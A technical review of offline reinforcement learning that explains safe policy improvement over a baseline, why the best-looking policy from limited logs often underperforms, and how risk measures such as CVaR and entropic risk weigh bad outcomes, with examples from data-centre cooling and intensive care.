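# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and conservative policy selection from limited data

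## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, such as a program that controls a machine or recommends treatments, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state, where it chooses again. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and the aim is to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most reinforcement learning algorithms do this by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch" reinforcement learning, the agent must instead learn a better policy from a fixed set of records of an earlier policy's decisions alone. The records are finite and usually cover some actions much better than others, so the new policy can look better than the one in use but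 perform worse after deployment.

### States, actions and rewards

For example, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the control of air-cooling units in a commercial data centre. The state consists of about 80 numbers, which the system collects every two to five minutes. They include the temperature and humidity in the aisles between the server racks, the water and air temperatures at each cooling unit, and the power the servers draw. The action sets a fan speed and a valve opening for every unit, so a room with 11 units needs 22 numbers per decision. The reward is a constant minus penalties for fan power (which grows with the cube of fan speed), cold water use, and temperatures close to or above a safety threshold. In most such rooms, the existing policy is a set of simple feedback controllers, one per unit,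 which operators tune by hand and run conservatively to prevent overheating.

The standard model of a problem like this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

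One run of a policy produces a series of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return of that run is their discounted sum:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite and determines how far ahead the agent plans. A common rule of thumb takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps as the planning horizon, which is 20 steps when $\gamma = 0.95$. At that discount factor, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. The performance of a policy $\pi$ in an MDP $M$, written $\rho(\pi, M)$, is its average return from the starting state.

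### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The immediate reward is often a poor guide to a good decision. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reviews a study of sepsis treatment by Raghu and colleagues in which each action was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The reward came only at the end of the patient's record and was positive if the patient survived, so early doses had to be evaluated by an outcome that came much later.

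Value functions do this bookkeeping. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever the policy recommends there, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equation connects the value of a state to the values of the states that can come next:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

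The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The expression in square brackets is $Q^\pi(s,a)$.

A toy version of the server room has two states, "cool" and "hot". Suppose that under some policy, each step in the cool state gives a reward of 1 and the room turns hot with probability 0.1, while each step in the hot state gives no reward and the room always cools down by the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bellman equation becomes two equations, $V(\text{cool}) = 1 + 0.9\,[0.9\,V(\text{cool}) + 0.1\,V(\text{hot})]$ and $V(\text{hot}) = 0.9\,V(\text{cool})$. Solving them gives a value of about 9.17 for the cool state and 8.26 for the hot one.

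Once the agent has $Q^\pi$, it can improve the policy by switching to the action with the highest $Q$-value in each state. Policy iteration alternates between computing the current policy's values and improving the policy in this way until nothing changes. In a finite MDP, it ends at an optimal policy. However, it needs $T$ and $R$, which an offline agent does not have.

### The dataset and the estimated model

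What the agent has is a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions, each of which records a state, the action someone took there, the reward and the next state. If states and actions are few enough to list, the obvious thing to do is count. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the dataset contains action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of times state $s'$ followed. The estimated model $\hat{M}$ uses the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities:

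$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

and it uses the mean observed reward as $\hat{R}(s,a)$. The simplest form of offline learning finds the optimal policy for $\hat{M}$ and deploys it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call this "Basic RL" and use it as the method to beat; control theorists know it as certainty equivalence.

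The weakness of an estimated frequency is that it doesn't show how many records it is based on. Suppose the log of the toy server room holds ten transitions from the cool state. On average, the room should turn hot in one of them, but in about 35% of such logs it never does. The estimated model then rules out overheating and values the cool state at 10 instead of 9.17. Ten thousand transitions without an overheating would produce the same estimate, but with much stronger evidence. For an action that nobody ever took in some state, $N(s,a)$ is zero and the formula is undefined. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) sets all the transition probabilities to zero in that case, which assumes that nothing happens afterwards. This is a convention rather than an estimate, and where all rewards are negative it would make an untried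 action look attractive.

(Counting also breaks down when the state is 80 continuous sensor readings, since no exact state ever recurs. Methods for such problems replace the table of values with a neural network and need some substitute for the counts. The basic theory of safe improvement is easiest to follow in the finite case.)

The behaviour policy produced the records in the dataset. The baseline policy is the one now in use, which a replacement has to match. The two are often the same, as when a hospital wants to improve on the practice that its own records document. Laroche and colleagues assume that they are the same and that the learner knows the baseline's action probabilities. Other methods need only the baseline's average performance, and Galesloot and colleagues note that a learner can also estimate the baseline from the data.

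The behaviour policy determines the dataset's coverage, meaning how well the records represent the states and actions that another policy would visit. Competent behaviour policies tend to give narrow coverage, because skilled people do not try every option. In the intensive-care records behind *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. The study again used 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, so the combinations that include a vasopressor share the remaining 15% or so of the decisions, and each will have few records for any particular kind of patient. Zhan and colleagues had the same difficulty with their cooling logs, which came from conventional controllers and covered a small part of what the fans and valves can do.

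### Why the agent cannot simply experiment

In many applications, supplementing a sparse dataset with more of the relevant data is impossible or takes too long. Laroche and colleagues give crop management and clinical tests as cases where the outcome of a decision becomes clear only after several years. They add that many deployed agents run on numerous separate devices that nobody can patch quickly, so a bad update may stay in effect for a long time.

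The other main reason to learn from a fixed dataset is to avoid harm. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that in adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, patients, users and students are part of the environment. An algorithm that learns by trial and error makes its worst decisions early, when it knows least, and in these settings those decisions would affect people. Training in a simulator would avoid this, but accurate simulators of human psychology and biology are hard to build. Server rooms are also hard to simulate. Zhan and colleagues report that even simulators based on fluid dynamics leave large gaps between simulated and real behaviour, and the operators of a production data centre tolerate no safety violations.

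Logs accumulate during normal operation at no extra risk, and they can be valuable. Zhan and colleagues trained a policy on such logs and ran it in a production data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy without violating the safety limits. They had built a good deal of physics into their model to make up for the narrow data, so the result does not show that an off-the-shelf method would have done as well. Before any such trial begins, there is also the question of whether the policy is good enough to deploy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) raises this question about hospitals, where nobody should deploy a policy learned from patient records without first certifying, with a stated level of confidence, that it improves on current practice.

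### Two kinds of uncertainty

Certifying a policy learned from a fixed dataset requires care about what the agent is uncertain of. Suppose a gambler can bet on heads with either of two coins. The gambler knows the first is fair, but the second is unfamiliar and has been tossed only twice, landing heads both times. An estimate from frequencies alone gives the second coin a 100% chance of heads. But a fair coin lands heads twice in a row one time in four, and even a coin with a 30% chance of heads does so about one time in eleven.

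The uncertainty about the first coin's next toss is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even when the gambler knows everything about the coin. The second coin has that uncertainty too, but the gambler also doesn't know its bias, which is epistemic uncertainty. In a similar example from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), someone flips the coin a thousand times and becomes far surer of its bias, but the next flip is as random as before.

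An offline learner can usually leave the baseline policy in place, so it matters a lot whether a proposed change rests on two records or two thousand. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) remark in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant to an agent that must decide, but the offline learner is usually not in that position.

In an MDP, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of returns across runs of one policy when $T$ and $R$ are exactly known. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about $T$ and $R$ themselves. Older papers sometimes call these "inherent" and "parameter" uncertainty. Risk measures on the return mostly address aleatoric uncertainty, while planning against a set of plausible models addresses epistemic uncertainty.

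*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although textbooks often define this uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In Young's construction, a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, determines the label at one location, while every training example comes from another location, where the labels are coin flips independent of the bit. The training examples don't reduce the uncertainty about the first location, however many there are, but one observation taken there removes all of it. Young also considers an intermediate case, where a small fraction $\eta$ of the samples comes from the informative location and the labels there are noisy. A dataset of $n$ samples is then of almost no use for determining the bit unless $\eta$ is at least on the order of $1/n$.

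The construction concerns prediction rather than policies, but it carries over easily to logged decisions. An action that the behaviour policy never takes in some state corresponds to a location that the log never samples. Another year of logs from the same controller will not help, and a log of 10,000 decisions is hardly better than no log for learning about an action that operators choose once in 100,000 decisions. Offline learners therefore have to decide how to act under uncertainty they cannot reduce.

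### Four meanings of "safe"

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term", with some justification. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which most of the field cites, covers methods with quite different aims, and a method that is safe in one sense can be unsafe in another.

A policy is often called safe if it rarely has very bad runs. García and Fernández repeat an example by Heger in which two policies have almost the same expected return, $311 + 2\gamma$ and $310 + 2\gamma$. In the worst case, the first policy gets only $44 + 2\gamma$, while the second gets $310 + 2\gamma$. An agent that maximises expected return picks the first policy, but one that gives any weight to bad outcomes picks the second. The example involves no epistemic uncertainty, since all the probabilities are given.

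Safety can also mean that the policy obeys constraints. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common approach in which the agent maximises expected reward subject to safety conditions, such as a limit on the probability of entering a forbidden state. A third sense, safe exploration, requires the agent to avoid doing damage while it is still learning what works, perhaps by using demonstrations or a teacher's advice. Offline learning meets this requirement during training because the agent takes no actions, but the policy can still do damage once it is deployed.

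In the fourth sense, the main one in the literature on learning from limited records, a new policy is safe if it is unlikely to perform worse than the policy already in use. Galesloot and colleagues stress that improvement over a baseline is a guarantee about performance, and that it protects against dangerous states only to the extent that the baseline was acceptable and the reward reflects the danger. The cooling reward, for example, penalizes high temperatures but does not forbid them, so a policy could in principle beat the old controllers on total reward by saving a lot of fan power and letting the aisles run somewhat too warm. Anyone who needs a hard limit has to impose it separately.

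### The safe-improvement criterion

Write $\pi_b$ for the baseline, $\pi$ for the policy that the learner produces and $M^*$ for the true environment. Safe policy improvement is the task of finding a $\pi$ such that

$$P\big(\rho(\pi, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\zeta$ is the performance loss that the user will accept, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a larger loss. If the baseline has a performance of 100, with $\zeta = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the new policy must reach at least 98 with probability at least 95%. Despite its name, the criterion permits a policy slightly worse than the baseline when $\zeta$ is positive. It also puts no limit on the loss in the remaining 5% of cases. Since $\rho$ is an average over runs, the criterion also allows a policy whose individual runs vary widely.

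The probability in the criterion can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, the environment is fixed and the dataset is random, so if many teams each collected a dataset of this size and ran the same algorithm, at most a fraction $\delta$ of them would get a policy that falls short. In the second, which Laroche and colleagues take as their starting point, the dataset is fixed and the probability expresses what a Bayesian believes about the environment after seeing the data. The uncertainty is epistemic in both cases, so it would disappear with enough data about every state and action, and the optimal policy for the estimated model would then meet the criterion.

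A learner can always satisfy the criterion, even with $\zeta = 0$, by returning the baseline unchanged, so the criterion needs an objective alongside it. Laroche and colleagues start from one that Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010, which is to maximise expected performance over the plausible environments among the policies that meet the criterion.

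## Why the policy that looks best in a small dataset is often worse

The simplest offline learner, Basic RL, deploys the policy with the highest value in the estimated model. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen policy can perform worse than the baseline most of the time. A problem with one state and one decision shows why.

### Ten alternatives to a known baseline

Suppose the baseline action succeeds 60% of the time, and the learner has enough records to estimate this rate exactly. Ten alternatives each succeed 50% of the time, but the learner has only $n$ trials of each. It switches to the alternative with the highest observed success rate if that rate is above 60%, and every such switch lowers its true success rate by ten percentage points.

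With two trials, an alternative looks better than the baseline only if both trials succeed, which has probability $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The probability that this happens for none of the ten is $0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$, so at least one alternative looks better in about 94% of datasets. In general, if $p_n$ is the probability that a given alternative looks better after $n$ trials,

$$p_n = \sum_{k > 0.6n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.5^{\,n}, \qquad P(\text{at least one looks better}) = 1 - (1 - p_n)^{10}$$

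| Trials of each alternative | Successes needed to look better | Probability for one alternative | Probability for at least one of ten | Average true success rate of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 94% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 13 | 0.13 | 76% | 52.4% |
| 200 | 121 | 0.0018 | 2% | 59.8% |

Even with 20 trials of every alternative, the learner gives up the better action in three datasets out of four. The error rate also depends on the number of alternatives. With only one, the learner would choose wrongly 25% of the time after two trials, while with a hundred, it would still choose wrongly about 17% of the time after 200 trials of each.

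### The optimizer's curse

Each individual estimate in this example is unbiased. With two trials, an action's observed rate is 0%, 50% or 100% with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which averages to the true 50%. But the highest of the ten observed rates averages about 97%, because choosing the highest rate selects the action that had the luckiest trials.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. In its simplest case, three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The effect shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper originally reported. *Correction to: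 "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the discrepancy to a faulty simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

The estimate for the chosen option can therefore be inflated without the choice being bad. When all three options are equally good, the estimate exceeds the true value by the most, but the learner loses nothing by its choice. In the ten-alternatives example, the learner can end up with a worse action because it compares one well-measured action with ten poorly measured ones, and only the poorly measured ones can have estimates far above their true values. Offline learners often face this kind of comparison, since the baseline is frequently the policy that produced the records and is therefore well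 measured.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with prior knowledge, and it works only if the prior is roughly right. Suppose the learner's prior for each alternative is equivalent to having seen five successes in ten trials. An alternative that then succeeds in two trials out of two gets an estimate of 7/12, or 58%, and the learner keeps the baseline. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, the estimate is 75% and the learner still switches.

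Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, studied estimation error in MDPs using records from a mail-order clothing company that decides every few weeks whether to send each customer a catalogue. The 64 states summarise how recently, how often and how expensively a customer has bought. The researchers split 164 million observations into 250 subsamples and estimated the value of the company's existing policy from each. The full data gave an average value of \$28.54, while the subsample estimates averaged \$28.65, with a standard deviation of 97 cents. The bias was negligible for this fixed policy, but an estimate from about 657,000 observations could easily be off by a dollar.

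When the learner uses the same data to choose a policy and to estimate its value, the estimate tends to be too high. Mannor and colleagues consider two actions whose expected rewards are both zero. If the rewards have unit variance and there are $n$ samples of each action, the higher of the two sample means averages $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or about 0.056 for $n = 100$. The catalogue problem has $2^{64}$ deterministic policies. Their estimated values aren't independent, because they share the same counts, but there are still far more ways for a policy to look good by chance than with two actions.

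Mannor and colleagues recommend choosing the policy on one part of the data and estimating its value on another. This removes the selection bias from the estimate but does not improve the chosen policy. They doubt that a general procedure could improve it, because the data lack the information needed to identify the optimal policy.

### How an error spreads to other states

In a problem with many steps, the learner takes a maximum at every state, and the result affects the values of earlier states. Q-learning, the algorithm behind many of the methods in this field, starts from arbitrary $Q$-values and repeatedly applies a version of the Bellman equation that assumes the best next action:

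$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This update is called a Bellman backup, since it carries value backwards from $s'$ to $s$. It carries errors backwards in the same way.

Suppose the ten-alternatives decision is the last in a longer task, and success there gives a reward of 1. One step earlier, the agent can either stop with a certain reward of 0.7 or continue to that decision. With $\gamma = 0.9$, continuing is worth at most $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, so the agent should stop. But with two trials of each alternative, the learner values the last state at 1.0 in 94% of datasets. It therefore values continuing at 0.9, gives up the 0.7, and then takes an action that is really worth 0.5. It makes this mistake even though its model of the rewards and transitions at the earlier state is exact. The error also affects the values of states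 further back, discounted by 0.9 at each step.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put a bound on this process. Let $e_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the learner's $Q$-value and the optimal one after $k$ rounds of backups, and $b_k(s,a)$ the new error that round $k$ introduces. Then

$$e_k(s,a) \le b_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

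If each round adds at most $b$ of error at any state and action, the total error is at most $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100b$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Because of the maximum over $a'$, a single badly estimated action is enough to raise the bound for every state that leads to it. Kumar and colleagues also mapped the errors in a small gridworld, where unconstrained backups carried large errors from rarely visited areas into well-covered ones.

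### Values for actions nobody tried

If a dataset contains no trials of an action, tabular Q-learning never updates that action's initial value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that the algorithm then finds the optimal policy for a modified environment, in which taking an untried action ends the run and gives that initial value as the reward. If the programmer initialises the table at 10 in a task whose true returns never exceed 5, every untried action has a higher estimated value than any return in the dataset.

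A neural network replaces this arbitrary constant with an estimate based on similar inputs. Training fits the network only at state-action pairs in the dataset, so its output elsewhere can be far too high or too low. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. The errors initially have no consistent direction, but the maximum in the backup selects the estimates that are too high.

Their smallest example uses an older method that estimates an action's value from records of the same action in similar states. There are two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. Only $a_1$ in $s_0$ earns a reward, of 1, and it moves the agent to $s_1$. The best policy takes $a_1$ in $s_0$, then $a_0$ in $s_1$ to return to $s_0$, and repeats. The dataset contains one record of each of these steps, so it shows only optimal behaviour. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the method correctly learns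 values of 5.26 for $a_1$ in $s_0$ and 4.74 for $a_0$ in $s_1$. But since it has only one record of $a_1$, it also assigns 5.26 to that action in $s_1$. The learner therefore chooses $a_1$ in both states and gets stuck in $s_1$, where it earns nothing.

For a finite problem, Fujimoto and colleagues write the error exactly. Let $\epsilon(s,a)$ be the true value of an action under a policy $\pi$ minus the value learned from the data, $\hat{Q}^\pi$. With the reward depending only on $s$ and $a$ and estimated correctly, their equation simplifies to

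$$\epsilon(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big[\big(T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,\hat{V}^\pi(s') + T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a')\Big]$$

where $\hat{V}^\pi(s')$ is the average of $\hat{Q}^\pi(s',a')$ over the policy's actions. The first term is the local error in the transition probabilities, weighted by how much the learner values each next state, and the second is the error inherited from later steps. If the environment is deterministic, one record of an action makes its local error zero, so a policy that stays within the recorded actions has no extrapolation error at all. In a random environment, even well-recorded actions keep some error.

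### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms were nominally "off-policy", meaning that they could learn from data produced by a different policy. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this claim with DDPG, which trains one network to estimate $Q$-values and another to output the action with the highest estimate. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the learner had no interaction with it. They used three kinds of dataset:

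- **Final buffer.** They trained a DDPG agent for a million steps with heavy random noise in its actions, to get a varied dataset, and then trained a new agent on all the records.
- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side for a million steps on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced it.
- **Imitation.** The learner received a million transitions from a fully trained agent.

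The offline learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases. In the concurrent test, the gap appeared in every trial, even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same records. The data-collecting agent's value estimates were stable, while the offline learner's diverged. With expert data, the offline learner soon began to select actions the expert never took, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

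These results fit the extrapolation account, and another test supports it more directly. Fujimoto and colleagues built batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which generates actions similar to those in the dataset, adjusts them within a set range, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in all their tasks. When they allowed larger adjustments on the imitation data, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

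Kumar and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis, which they called bootstrapping error ("bootstrapping" means computing one estimate from another, as a Bellman backup does). They trained SAC, another standard algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The learned policy's actual returns were negative even though its $Q$-values were large and positive, and adding more expert data did not fix this. They then collected a million transitions each from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies, and ran several algorithms five times on each dataset. The unmodified algorithm, TD3, often did well on the random data but poorly on the near-optimal data. This suggests that the main problem is coverage rather than data quality, because a random policy tries all kinds of actions, while an expert does not show what happens after a mistake.

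This finding is in some tension with the final-buffer test, where the learner failed despite varied data. One possible reason is that TD3 counters overestimation by using the lower of two value estimates, which DDPG does not. Varied data may therefore be enough for TD3 but not for DDPG.

The failure also occurs when there are only a few actions to choose from. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari games, using data from a single behaviour policy, and found that they did worse than that policy. More recent algorithms avoid the problem mainly by staying close to the data, and it returns when they don't. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) varied how strongly a version of TD3 must imitate the recorded actions across nine simulated movement tasks. The mean score fell from 66.6 in the range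 with the strongest imitation to 41.9 in the middle range and 19.3 in the weakest.

### Why more records may not help

An online learner makes the same overestimates, but it corrects them by acting on them and seeing the results. Suppose an alternative in the first example has succeeded in both of its trials. An online learner tries it again, and if four of the next eight trials succeed, the observed success rate falls to 60%. The learner has corrected its mistake after a few failures. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimating unfamiliar actions can even be useful online, since it encourages exploration. An offline learner keeps choosing the overestimated action in its calculations but never sees what the action does. In the concurrent experiment, only the acting agent could test its own overestimates, and the other agent had to learn from the data those tests produced.

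*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual reinforcement learning researcher as someone who owns the simulator and can generate millions of runs from any policy under study. An analyst with a fixed log can't do this and, as with Young's hidden bit, a longer log from the same behaviour policy adds little about actions that policy rarely takes. If operators chose the baseline almost every time and tried each of the ten alternatives only twice, the learner would still go wrong in 94% of datasets, even with a million logged decisions.

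The problem is worse when decisions come in sequence. Suppose a new policy departs from the old one in three consecutive states, each time with an action that the old policy takes 1% of the time. Of the recorded runs that reach the first of these states, only about one in a million includes all three actions in sequence. The learner can combine records from different runs that reach the same states by other routes, but some states may be reachable only through the rare actions.

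Jiang and Xie measure coverage of actions by the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of an action and the behaviour policy's. If the behaviour policy picks uniformly among 11 actions, the ratio is never above 11. If the behaviour policy never takes an action that the new policy uses, the ratio is infinite, however long the log is. For this reason, operators of systems that make one-step decisions, such as recommendations, often add a little random choice so that later learners can compare actions.

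## Measuring risk in the return

The mean return does not capture aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of returns across runs of the same policy. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive treatment plan that has the best outcome for most patients but harms a minority. A doctor might prefer a milder plan, even if most patients do slightly worse on it. A risk measure turns the distribution of returns into one number, as the mean does, but it usually gives bad outcomes extra weight. A risk-averse agent looks for the policy that maximizes this number.

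### The main risk measures

Suppose policy A returns 10 in 90% of runs and 0 in the other 10%, while policy B returns 9 or 7 with equal probability. Different measures rank the two policies differently:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.00 | 8.00 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 4.50 | 7.50 | B |
| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 8.41 | 7.95 | A |
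| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 4.49 | 7.76 | B |
| Value at risk, 20% level | 10.00 | 7.00 | A |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 5.00 | 7.00 | B |

Entropic risk comes from exponential utility, which Howard and Matheson brought to Markov decision processes in 1972. The agent assigns a return $X$ the utility $-e^{-\lambda X}$, where a larger $\lambda > 0$ means more aversion to risk, so losing one unit hurts more than gaining one unit helps. Converting the average utility back into units of return gives

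$$-\frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X) \quad \text{for small } \lambda$$

In the example, the preference switches from A to B at about $\lambda = 0.16$. That number means little by itself, since it depends on the units of the reward. (Many papers write $\beta$ for $-\lambda$, so that a negative $\beta$ means risk aversion.) Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use the fact that entropic risk is also a worst-case mean, where an adversary can change the probabilities of the runs but is penalized for moving them far from their true values.

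Mean-variance objectives subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean return. They are easy to interpret, but they count unusually high returns as risk. Suppose a policy returns 10 in a tenth of its runs and 0 otherwise. It never does worse than a policy that always returns 0, but its score is $1 - 4.5 = -3.5$ when the penalty is half the variance, so the agent would choose the certain 0. Mean-variance objectives are also hard to optimise. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the agent knows the transition probabilities, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

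Value at risk at level $\tau$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the return. At the 20% level, policy A scores 10 because only 10% of its runs fail, and it would still score 10 if those runs returned −1,000. CVaR accounts for how bad the failures are by averaging the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. The worst 20% of policy A's runs are half failures and half ordinary runs, so their mean is 5.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that most algorithms use:

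$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \max_b \Big\{ b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b - X)^+\big] \Big\}, \qquad (x)^+ = \max(x, 0)$$

Here $b$ is a target and $(b - X)^+$ is the shortfall below it. For policy A with $\tau = 0.2$ and a target between 0 and 10, only the failed runs fall short, so the average shortfall is $0.1b$ and the expression in braces equals $0.5b$. It rises to 5 at $b = 10$, then decreases because the ordinary runs fall short too. The target that maximises the expression is the value at risk. The runs that make up the worst 20% change with the policy, so the formula instead uses an ordinary average over all runs, which an algorithm can estimate and optimise.

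CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning it meets four conditions. A policy that never returns less than another must not score lower, adding a fixed amount to every return must raise the score by that amount, and doubling every return must double the score. Finally, the score of two combined returns must be at least the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk never counts as a disadvantage. Entropic risk fails the doubling condition, and value at risk fails the last one. For example, a bet that loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise pays nothing has a value at risk of 0 at the 5% level, but two such independent bets lose at least 100 with probability 7.8%, so together they score −100.

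Spectral measures are weighted averages of the quantiles, with weights that never increase as outcomes improve. CVaR gives equal weight to every quantile below $\tau$ and none to the rest. The average of the mean and the 20% CVaR is also spectral, and equals 7.0 for policy A and 7.5 for policy B.

Optimized certainty equivalents generalise the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to $\max_b \{ b + \mathbb{E}[u(X - b)] \}$, where $u$ is a concave utility function. Setting $u(x) = -(-x)^+/\tau$ gives CVaR, $u(x) = (1 - e^{-\lambda x})/\lambda$ gives entropic risk, and $u(x) = x - cx^2$ gives the mean minus $c$ times the variance. An algorithm built for the general form can therefore handle all three.

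### When today's plan looks wrong tomorrow

A static risk measure applies to the total return of a run. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the main attraction of static measures as ease of interpretation. For example, most people can understand "the worst 5% of runs return 40 on average." But an agent using a static measure can come to prefer a different plan from the one it chose at the start.

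Suppose an agent wants to maximise the 50% CVaR. With probability 0.5, the run ends immediately with a return of 20. Otherwise, the agent reaches a state where it can take a guaranteed return of 4 or gamble on getting 10 or 0 with equal probability. Before the run starts, the worst half of possible runs are those that reach this state. Gambling gives them a mean return of 5, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent recalculates the CVaR after reaching the state, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is a return of 0, so it now prefers the guaranteed 4.

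The agent has learned only things that the plan already covered. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the same problem with static tail measures in finance, where tomorrow's assessment of a position can contradict today's without any new information.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines a sequence of risk assessments as time-consistent if, whenever two plans cost the same now and one is at most as risky as the other from the next step onwards, that plan is also at most as risky today. The paper also cites a proof that, under a few standard conditions, every time-consistent measure has a recursive form, in which each step applies a one-step risk measure to the next step's result.

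Measures with this form are called nested. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study nested CVaR, which replaces the average over next states in the Bellman equation with a CVaR:

$$Q_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

where $h$ is the time step. In the gambling example, nested CVaR takes the certain 4, and it would make the same choice before the run. Du and colleagues recommend it for problems in which some states are unacceptable at any time. For instance, a small unmanned helicopter may suffer a control failure at any step, and must not crash into nearby workers when it does.

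However, nested measures can be far more conservative than their risk level suggests. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which independently gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The mean return is 9 and the static 10% CVaR is about 7.15. The nested 10% CVaR is 0, because the reward is 0 in the worst 10% of outcomes at every step. A return of 0 requires all ten steps to fail, which has a probability of one in ten billion. The nested value is hard to interpret because it does not describe the worst 10% of runs or any other fixed share.

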